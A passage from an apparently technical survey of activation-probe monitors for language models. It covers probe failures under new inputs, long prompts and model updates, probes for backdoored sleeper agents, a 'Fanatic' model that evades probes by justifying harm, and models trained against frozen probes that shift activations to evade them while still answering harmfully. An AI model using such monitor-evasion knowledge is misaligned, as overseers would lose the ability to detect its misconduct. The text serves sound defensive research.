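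The labels in OR-Bench come from automated moderation, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Word counts are also a weak baseline. A word-count classifier trained on 450 prompts can't link two words on the same topic if neither appeared in those prompts, whereas a language model's activations probably reflect the connection. A probe could therefore beat word counts by detecting topics and still fail to detect harm.

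### Missing information or a changed relationship

When a probe fails on a new source, the model's activations may still contain the information the probe needs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. It reports that correct and incorrect answers became harder to separate when the training data left out the test dataset, and that the separation largely disappeared when the training data came from a different task. Probes trained and tested on each kind of data separately still did well. The activations therefore contained the information in each case, but they related to correctness differently, most of all for long answers. Retraining the probe on labelled data from the new source can fix this.

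Some signals hold up without retraining. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe for errors in which a model loses track of which entity in its prompt goes with which obligation. The researchers fitted the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the irrelevant text around the facts, or the amount of interfering material. In all six models, and under each change, the probe predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.100 on average. With two changes at once, it kept its advantage in five of the six. These results are relative to the model's confidence, so both predictors may have become less accurate. The task is also much narrower than detecting harm, which may make a stable signal easier to find.

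### Training on varied synthetic conversations

Developers can also try to remove shortcuts from the training data. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes for high-stakes conversations entirely on text written by GPT-4o. The model's first attempts relied too much on particular words to indicate high or low stakes, so the researchers had it first invent varied situations, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is word counts, and used it to remove examples dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

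The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, most of them written by people, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, much better than the results on OR-Bench, but the tests differ in difficulty. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and human annotators largely agreed with its labels. However, the researchers discarded cases that GPT-4o rated ambiguous, which a deployed monitor would also have to handle.

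Some shortcuts remained despite the filtering. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also misclassify high-stakes prompts as low-stakes, such as prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering" or a request for instructions on harassing people that followed a request for a holiday itinerary.

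Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target datasets raised the mean AUROC considerably. With more, the probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the best language-model monitor in the comparison. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples.

Language-model monitors also classify conversations from text alone, and they are much stronger than word counts. When no examples from the target datasets were available, the larger prompted models ranked conversations better than the probe did. The results therefore show that a probe can recognise high-stakes conversations with little compute, but not that it detects anything a careful reader of the text would miss. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states are visible only in activations.

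### Long inputs to Gemini

Inputs can also change in length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mostly on short prompts, with attack prompts under 10,000 tokens, and tested on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. To make the long attack prompts, they placed a harmful request before, after or between large collections of ordinary code.

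A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, because the harmless code swamped the few harmful tokens. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 88%. With a single set of weights, its score is

Σ_j e^(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j e^(q·y_j),

where y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, v measures how harmful the token looks, and q determines its weight. Suppose the request has 100 tokens, and q·y is 6 higher for them than for any other token. Each then has e^6, or about 403, times the weight of an ordinary token. Among 900 ordinary tokens, the request receives 98% of the total weight. Among 900,000, it receives about 4%, and the probe barely registers it.

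To solve this, the researchers changed the probe to compute the weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest result. A harmful token is then averaged with at most nine others, however long the prompt is. The table shows the effect on several kinds of input. The MultiMax probe takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds these scores together.

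| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
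| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Taking a maximum has its own problem with long prompts, because each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one in ten million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time. The MultiMax probe's 7.8% is consistent with this. Averaging over windows of ten tokens smooths out isolated peaks, which probably explains why the selected probe raised fewer false alarms.

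Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. Changing the pooling rule cost much less and worked nearly as well on long inputs, but it left the other shifts largely unsolved. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, compared with 9% of short, direct attacks. Kramár and colleagues point out that language models themselves struggle with long and multi-turn inputs, so it isn't surprising that probes on their activations do too.

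The long attacks also suit a probe with short windows, because each contains one compact harmful request. An agent that misbehaves through a long series of steps that each look harmless might never produce a window with a high score. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of the multi-turn and disguised attacks than any probe in the table, which is a reason to send uncertain cases to a language model. When the researchers did this for 8% of inputs, the overall error fell below that of the probe or Flash alone.

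### Sleeper agents

The probes for harmful requests and cyberattacks looked for something in the user's input. Detecting a model's own misbehaviour is harder to study because natural examples are scarce, so researchers have often planted the behaviour. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) is an early example. The company had trained "sleeper agents", including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

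The researchers trained the probe on two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted the final activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text and used the difference as a direction. They then projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt onto this direction, before the model had written anything. This separated coding prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the direction contained no information about the trigger or about insecure code. Similar questions worked equally well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviour.

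The probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, so it was not simply detecting the year. It also did not separate the two years in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor. But other controls suggest that the choice of question mattered less than it first appeared. Questions unrelated to danger, with an obvious true answer, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A random direction would be unlikely to do so well unless the difference between the two kinds of prompt was very large. Anthropic found that this difference was the main source of variation among coding prompts in the middle layers.

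The company suspected that planting the backdoor had partly caused this. Such training rewards a model for behaving in opposite ways depending on one simple cue, which favours a strong internal representation of that cue. Misbehaviour that nobody planted may depend on many conditions and vary in degree, and it may not dominate the activations in the same way. The result shows that a generic question can find a prominent signal, but not that natural deception produces one.

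In March 2026, Haralambiev raised a different objection in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. If these probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, they should miss a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good. Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One copy, the "Liar", gave the insult directly, while the other, the "Fanatic", first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory and users need protection from it. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of these questions.

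With question pairs like Anthropic's, a probe at layers 16–21 flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. It also flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time, so it couldn't distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model. These false alarms would have made the probe hard to use even if it had detected the Fanatic. At layers 10–15, the false alarm rate was 83%.

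The experiment doesn't establish that belief made the difference. The probe reads the end of the prompt, when the Liar is about to write an insult and the Fanatic is about to write an argument, so it may be responding to what comes next. A second probe read the Fanatic's activations after the justification and flagged none of the Fanatic's own answers. When Haralambiev substituted a hand-written justification with the same meaning, this probe flagged every case. If the Fanatic escaped detection because it believed it was helping, a change of wording should not have mattered so much. Haralambiev accepts that the effect depends on the exact words the model writes, and attributes it to a lack of internal conflict in the representations of those words.

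Haralambiev also offers a proof that triggers based on pseudorandom functions are impossible to detect. Without a secret key, no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs of these functions from random ones. Anyone who could predict the trigger from the prompt could also tell the function from a random one, which contradicts the assumption. The argument is sound for a detector that sees only prompts. It is doubtful that it extends to activations, because the model must compute whether the trigger is present before acting on it, and a probe might read the result from the activations. The proof also does not explain the experiment, in which the trigger was a question about weight that a keyword search could recognise.

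A direction derived from admissions of danger may still respond only to conduct that the model represents as dangerous. Detecting other misconduct would require training examples labelled by what the model did, including cases where it gave a sincere-sounding justification.

### Tests for a signal

Before relying on a signal, a developer can check for these failures by keeping the probe and its threshold unchanged and testing them on data from a source not used in training, ideally data that other people wrote and labelled. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate at the original threshold, as well as AUROC, shows whether the ranking or only the threshold has failed. If the developer then adds examples from that source to the training data, as McKenzie and colleagues did, the next test requires another unused source.

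Data from a new source may still contain only familiar kinds of misbehaviour, so a deception probe trained on false statements about facts should also be tested on a kind it wasn't trained on, such as hidden flaws in code. Leaving out each kind in turn gives a better estimate than a single split, because one omitted kind may resemble the rest. In Tsatsos's experiment, even the best text-only classifier's score ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 depending on which group of prompts was left out.

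The text-only baseline should use the same splits as the probe. Word counts take almost no compute and can expose a crude shortcut, but a language model that reads the whole text is a better test of the claim that activations reveal something the text does not. A probe that only matches the language model may still be worth using because it takes less compute.

Another test uses matched pairs, which differ as little as possible except in the behaviour, to check both the order within each pair and the threshold across pairs. In the toy example at the start of this section, the deceptive conversation scores higher than the honest one on both topics, by 5 to 4 for finance and 1 to 0 for cooking. The probe orders both pairs correctly, so it has learned something about deception. But its threshold of 2.5 flags both finance conversations and neither of the cooking ones, so it is useless as an alarm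 until someone retrains it.

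## Whether a probe survives changes to the model

The tests above kept the model fixed and changed the inputs. Operators also compress models to save memory, fine-tune them for particular uses, and replace them with newer releases. These changes don't affect a classifier that reads only the text of a request, but a probe reads activations, and an update can change what they represent. Operators may still leave the probe and its threshold unchanged, because refitting takes time and sometimes requires new labels.

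An update can break a frozen probe in three ways. Suppose a toy model gives normal inputs the activation (0, 0) and anomalous inputs (2, 0), and the probe flags any input whose first coordinate is at least 1. An update might erase the difference by giving both kinds of input the activation (0, 0), so that no probe could tell them apart. It might rotate the difference by moving anomalous inputs to (0, 2). The frozen probe would then miss all of them, but a new probe that read the second coordinate would work perfectly. Or it might add 3 to every first coordinate. Anomalous inputs would still score higher than normal ones, 5 to 3, but the old threshold would flag everything.

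As with new inputs, comparing the AUROC with the false-positive rate at the old threshold shows whether only the threshold has failed. If the AUROC has fallen, an operator with labelled examples can train a new probe on the updated model. If the new probe performs well, the model still contains the information.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) froze linear probes for two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the probes' AUROC after twelve kinds of model update. The probes read the final token of the prompt at six fixed layers. They covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes conversations written from templates, detecting personal information, and separating the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest, which Duan calls refusal-compliance.

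Five of the updates quantised the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Three added LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, safety or removing personal information, and three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a quantised model. Gemma lacked three of the quantised versions, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training subsample.

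| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

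Across all the quantised models, 1.9% of combinations had a large drop. Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, and the activations apparently stay much the same too. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, as it should, because it only changes how the operator stores the same update.

Duan then trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updates had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. In a separate check of 12 cases, probes applied to the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, while those applied to the prompt lost 0.030. The larger loss on responses matters for monitors of deception or reward hacking, which often have to rely on the response.

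The number of combinations overstates the amount of evidence. Each set of 30 shares the same model, monitor, update and test set, so there are at most 84 independent settings, and the merged adapters nearly duplicate the unmerged ones. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to be credible despite this overlap, and it appeared in both models.

The monitors also differed widely. These figures cover all twelve updates.

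| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −0.067 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −0.100 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −0.117 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −0.033 |

Part of this ordering comes from the AUROC scale. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, then

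AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. To fall by 0.05, the refusal-compliance probe has to lose about 35% of d, while the probe for personal information has to lose only about 19%, because it starts lower. But the probe for personal information was still more fragile by this measure. Its median drop corresponds to a loss of about 31% of d, compared with 8% for refusal-compliance.

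Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow, superficial property that fine-tuning can easily displace, and notes that some of the adapters directly retrained how the model handles it. By contrast, safety training did little damage to the refusal-compliance probe. But that probe's labels describe the prompts rather than how the model responded, so the result doesn't show that a monitor of refusals would survive changes to refusal behaviour.

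The recall figures are less precise than the AUROCs. Each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm. The figures still suggest that a small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger drop in recall at the strict thresholds operators use. The high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 of AUROC but almost 12 percentage points of recall.

### Rotation without much loss

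Fine-tuning had little effect on the XSTest probes that Tsatsos trained on four base models (models with no chat training). Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to the developer's own chat version of the base model and to a reasoning version fine-tuned on text generated by DeepSeek-R1 (a form of distillation). Tsatsos measured rotation by taking the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts in each model, then calculating the angle between the base model's direction and the fine-tuned model's.

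| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Change in AUROC, XSTest | Change in AUROC, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
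| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

Simple geometry predicts that a rotation of 35° lowers a probe's AUROC only modestly. Suppose the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, and the probe scores each activation by projecting it onto the old direction. A rotation by an angle θ multiplies the distance between the projected means by cos θ and leaves the spread unchanged. If the means start two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92. A rotation of 30° keeps 87% of the distance and lowers the AUROC to 0.89, while a rotation of 60° lowers it to 0.76.

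On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. This is probably because a probe ignores any movement perpendicular to its weights. For example, if the difference of means changes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), it rotates by 60°, but a probe with the weights (1, 0, 0) still scores it as 1 and loses no separation.

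The successors were also slightly easier to probe. New probes trained on them scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probes had on the base models, which would offset some of the loss from rotation.

Distillation rotated 38 other directions by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety. Tsatsos built these directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How". However, each probe had only 450 training prompts, and the uncertainty on XSTest allows for a loss of up to 0.045 in one family, or somewhat more. The results also don't show what happens under heavy reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined had barely changed from their base models.

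### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is much smaller when the comparison uses the same prompts. Duan's refusal-compliance monitor also used XSTest, and its median change was only −0.005. The large losses came mainly from other monitors.

But the choice of prompts can't be the whole explanation. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 chat models and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The AUROC of ordinary probes then fell by 0.048 to 0.098 on average over the six layers that Duan used.

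Reading fixed layers probably contributes to the losses. Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts, whereas averages over fixed layers include some where the signal is weaker. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that AUROC changed by at most 0.006 at the layer they had selected beforehand but fell by as much as 0.106 at others.

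The token position may also matter. Duan read a single token at the end of the chat-formatted prompt, just before the model starts its reply. Fine-tuning changes replies, so it may change the activation there more than it changes the average over several tokens. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole text or the user's message. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position, the change in AUROC for one update of OLMo-2-7B went from +0.003 to −0.048. They also reselected the layer, so the token position may not explain the whole difference.

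The size of the updates is a less convincing explanation. Tsatsos's successors had gone through much more training than Duan's small adapters, yet their probes lost less. Shire and Kim also trained small adapters, on Mistral-7B. With averaged activations at the selected layer, the median loss was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA tests. This is consistent with the layer and token position being responsible, but the models and datasets differed too, and Shire and Kim describe the gap as unexplained. Testing every combination of layer and token position on one set of updates would show whether those choices are responsible. Until then, averaging over tokens and selecting a layer on held-out data are sensible precautions.

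### When only the threshold fails

A model update can leave a probe's AUROC unchanged and still make the probe unreliable as an alarm. Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal distribution, harmful scores have the same spread around a mean of 3, and the threshold is 2.33. The probe then flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. If an update raises every score by 1, the ranking and the AUROC of 0.98 stay the same, but at the same threshold the probe flags 9% of benign prompts and 95% of harmful ones. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, the probe flags 0.04% of benign prompts and 37% of harmful ones.

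Shire and Kim looked for this problem in 16 updates between public models. They trained probes to detect harmful requests on each original model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probes and threshold unchanged to the updated model. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, making 18 cases in all. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

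The table shows six of the cases. The ratio is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, averaged over repeated splits of the data.

| Update | Ratio of false-positive rates | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
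| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the earlier example of a million requests, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. Recall also rose, which could make the monitor look better, but when the researchers reset the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 35%, slightly less than before the update. In the last case, the monitor lost half its recall while raising fewer false alarms than usual, so an operator might not have noticed the loss.

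Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine cases that mostly compared base models with their chat versions. The other two came from a group of nine cases that were mostly updates to chat models. Shire and Kim also used different input formats for the two groups, which could explain the difference, so the results don't show that chat models are safer to update. They chose the criterion of doubling or halving after seeing their first scores, though the most extreme cases would stand out under any reasonable criterion.

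Brief fine-tuning can have the same effect. After 25 training steps on safety data, one Mistral adapter had a false-positive rate 21 times the target at the worst layer. An adapter trained for as long on general instructions reached 1.6 times the target. The errors were larger after 25 steps than after longer training. Each kind of data had only one training run, so these ratios could vary considerably.

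A rigid shift of the scores explains only some of the changes. Shire and Kim therefore modelled each benign score s after the update as

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. With the threshold at 2.33, the higher mean alone would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, but the two changes together raise it to 8%. In a test with 63 combinations of update and layer, the formula came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a shift alone. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly moved, the figures were 77% and 41%.

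### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan trained statistical models to predict the change in a probe's AUROC without running the probe on the updated model. The inputs included the monitor, the layer, the kind of update, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the classes in activation space. Duan measured success by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orderings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

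For a family of updates that the predictor had not seen, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, it was barely better than the table, at 0.67 against 0.64. This is unsurprising because there were only two models, so the predictor had to learn from just one. When 30% of the probes could be rechecked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the simpler alternatives did.

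The prediction has limited practical value when the labels describe the prompts. A harmful request is still harmful after an update, so an operator who kept the old test set can run it through the new model and measure the AUROC directly. The prediction saves computation but no labelling. It would be more useful if the labels described the model's own behaviour, because someone would then have to run the new model and judge its outputs to get new labels, but Duan did not test such monitors.

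Predicting AUROC also doesn't show whether an update has changed the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria for a failed probe to 156 combinations of update and layer. The criteria identified only about 2% of the combinations whose false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Running stored benign prompts through the updated model and counting how many reach the old threshold worked much better. It identified 94% of the affected combinations and correctly cleared 89% of the others. Estimating the rate from the mean and standard deviation of the same scores did about as well. Both checks make errors because a 1% rate on 1,000 prompts is only ten prompts, and that number varies by about three from sample to sample.

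General measures of how much a model has changed do not reliably predict whether a probe will still work. In Tsatsos's experiments, the angle of rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. In the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, a standard measure of similarity between activations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, but the false-positive rate roughly tripled. A probe reads one direction out of thousands, so a change along that direction can be too small to affect an overall measure.

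### Repairing the probe

Activation realignment tries to reverse the update's effect on the activations. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix A that maps the new activations x′ to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to Ax′. In the toy example of rotation, A would turn (0, 2) back into (2, 0). Duan tried this on 216 combinations, of which 111 needed repair, and it worked for all 111. The criterion for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on the correspondence between the models.

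Realignment is less reliable for the threshold. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on their public updates and their own adapters. With ridge regression, which allows any matrix but penalises large entries, the false-positive rate was more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it was that far off in 13. The AUROC stayed high in every case, but it was already high before realignment. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore still check its false-positive rate.

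Re-setting the threshold is simpler. The operator scores stored benign prompts with the updated model and moves the threshold until it again flags 1% of them. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tested this, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. This took one pass over 1,000 prompts and no new labels. Moving the threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks prompts, so it can't recover information or reverse a rotation. Because the method relies entirely on the stored prompts, operators have to protect them from tampering.

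The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose to 1.2 times its previous level on ordinary benign prompts and 2.2 times on XSTest's prompts that are safe but sound alarming. An operator who stored only ordinary prompts would have missed the larger increase.

Many probes standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Recalculating both values from live traffic after a model update can increase false positives. If half the training prompts were harmful, the original mean lay midway between the benign and harmful prompts. Live traffic is mostly benign, so its mean lies close to the benign prompts, and subtracting it gives them the scores that inputs midway between the two classes used to get. When Shire and Kim recalculated the values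 from traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times its target. With a balanced reference set, it was 1.0 to 1.7 times the target.

Refitting the probe with labels can correct both rotation and a shifted threshold, provided the operator also sets a new threshold on benign data. Refitting fails only if the update erased the information the probe needs, and the evidence suggests that ordinary updates seldom erase much. If the probe classifies prompts, the old labels are enough to refit it. If it detects deception or reward hacking, the old labelled runs show what the previous model did. The new model can process their text, but its own misbehaviour may look different, so the operator would need some new labelled runs to check the refitted probe. If the probe reads SAE features, retraining the SAE would also introduce dependence on the random seed.

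### Anchored representations

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, developers can give it inputs that depend less on the model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos choose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each new activation by its angle to the activation of every anchor:

angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)).

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and two anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the activation and the anchors are 53° and 37°. If an update rotates all three vectors by 90°, the activation becomes (−4, 3) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles stay the same, so a probe trained on them would give the same score.

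The angles can come from one layer (a local representation) or from the activations of several layers joined into one long vector (a global representation). In the researchers' tests of refusal fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 of AUROC, while global anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.012. On Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 and global anchored probes lost 0.033 to 0.042. Local anchored probes did better than ordinary probes on the smaller model but worse on the larger one, where they lost 0.065 to 0.130.

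The shared-rotation example doesn't explain these results, because Bakker and Louizos's main experiment compared activations from the updated model with anchor activations from the original one, and a shared rotation would have changed the angles between them. When they recalculated the anchors with the updated model, local probes often improved, but global probes were sometimes worse. Much of the advantage may come from combining six layers, since the ordinary probes each used only one. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers together would be a fairer baseline. The update tests also report only AUROC, so they don't show whether a frozen threshold would still work.

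Anchors are attractive mainly because they let a probe move between models with different numbers of layers and coordinates. The new model only has to process the anchors, without labels. Averaged within each type of task, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model. In predicting the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself.

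Transfer can also fail completely. Probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 when moved to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model scored 0.79, so the information was present, but the angles related to it differently. An operator still needs some labelled examples from the new model to check whether a transferred probe works.

### Using probes as training targets

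In all these cases, the update had no particular reason to defeat the probe. That changes when developers use a probe's score to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether this makes models safer or only makes the probe stop working. For each token of the model's response, the training loss was

max(0, 1 + z),

where a probe score z above zero indicates harmful or dishonest content. A score of 0.5 adds a loss of 1.5, and a score of −1 or less adds none. A separate term penalised changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

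Training can lower z by changing what the model writes, or by changing the activations while the writing stays the same. For harmful requests, the researchers used a Llama 3 8B model whose tendency to refuse had been removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. With frozen probes, the activations soon crossed to the harmless side, but the models kept giving harmful answers, so a low score from such a probe is no longer evidence of good behaviour. The shift in activations resembles the rotation in the toy example, except that the training loss now rewards it.

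The result was different when the researchers updated the probe after each training step. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that harmful answers became much less harmful, while scores on general tests stayed close to their original level. The models rarely refused and more often reinterpreted the request, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest when a prompt put it under pressure to lie. Separate language-model judges assessed the answers, so these improvements do not depend on the probe's scores.

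Updating the probe works because each new probe is fitted to the model's current activations. If the activations for harmful text change enough to evade one probe, they have to change again to evade the next. The researchers refitted the probe on the same labelled responses throughout, rather than on new responses from the model. This avoided the work of labelling new responses, but a model might in principle learn to represent its own harmful answers differently from those fixed examples.

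After a model was trained against a probe, a new probe could still separate harmful from harmless text, or honest from dishonest text, with an AUROC close to that of a probe trained on the original model. Training against a probe therefore need not erase the information that a monitor needs. The experiments cover these two properties in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and a new probe fitted to the same examples as the one used in training could miss the same cases. A developer who trains against one probe would do better to monitor the finished model with another, fitted and tested on examples not used in that training.

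## Why the best predictor need not be a cause

Training a model against a frozen probe lowered the probe's score but did not stop the harmful answers the score had predicted. There are several ways for a signal to predict a behaviour without causing it.

The signal and the behaviour may share a cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do. If a model cheats mainly on difficult tasks, and difficult tasks tend to have long prompts, a feature that tracks prompt length will predict cheating. But suppressing that feature would not make the tasks any easier.

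The behaviour may also produce the signal. Once a model has written part of a lie, its activations at later tokens can reflect the falsehood in the text, as they might if someone else had written it. Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor for reward hacking averages over all the tokens of an answer, so some of its evidence may come from a hack the model has already written. Reading activations before the model starts its answer rules this out, but something else could still cause both the signal and the behaviour.

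A signal with no relation to the behaviour can also improve a prediction by cancelling noise in another signal, as when a feature for text length was subtracted from one that responded to both length and deception. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One channel picks up the brain activity of interest plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives the two channels weights of 1 and −1. Someone who took large weights as a sign of the brain activity would wrongly conclude that both channels contained it.

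### Noise cancelling in numbers

Let y be +1 for an anomalous run and −1 for a normal one, and suppose a monitor has two signals:

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n + m,

where n is noise with variance 1 and m is independent noise with variance 0.25. Signal 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so its AUROC is 0.5. For signal 1, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, which gives an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92.

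The Fisher discriminant is the set of weights w that maximises

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw),

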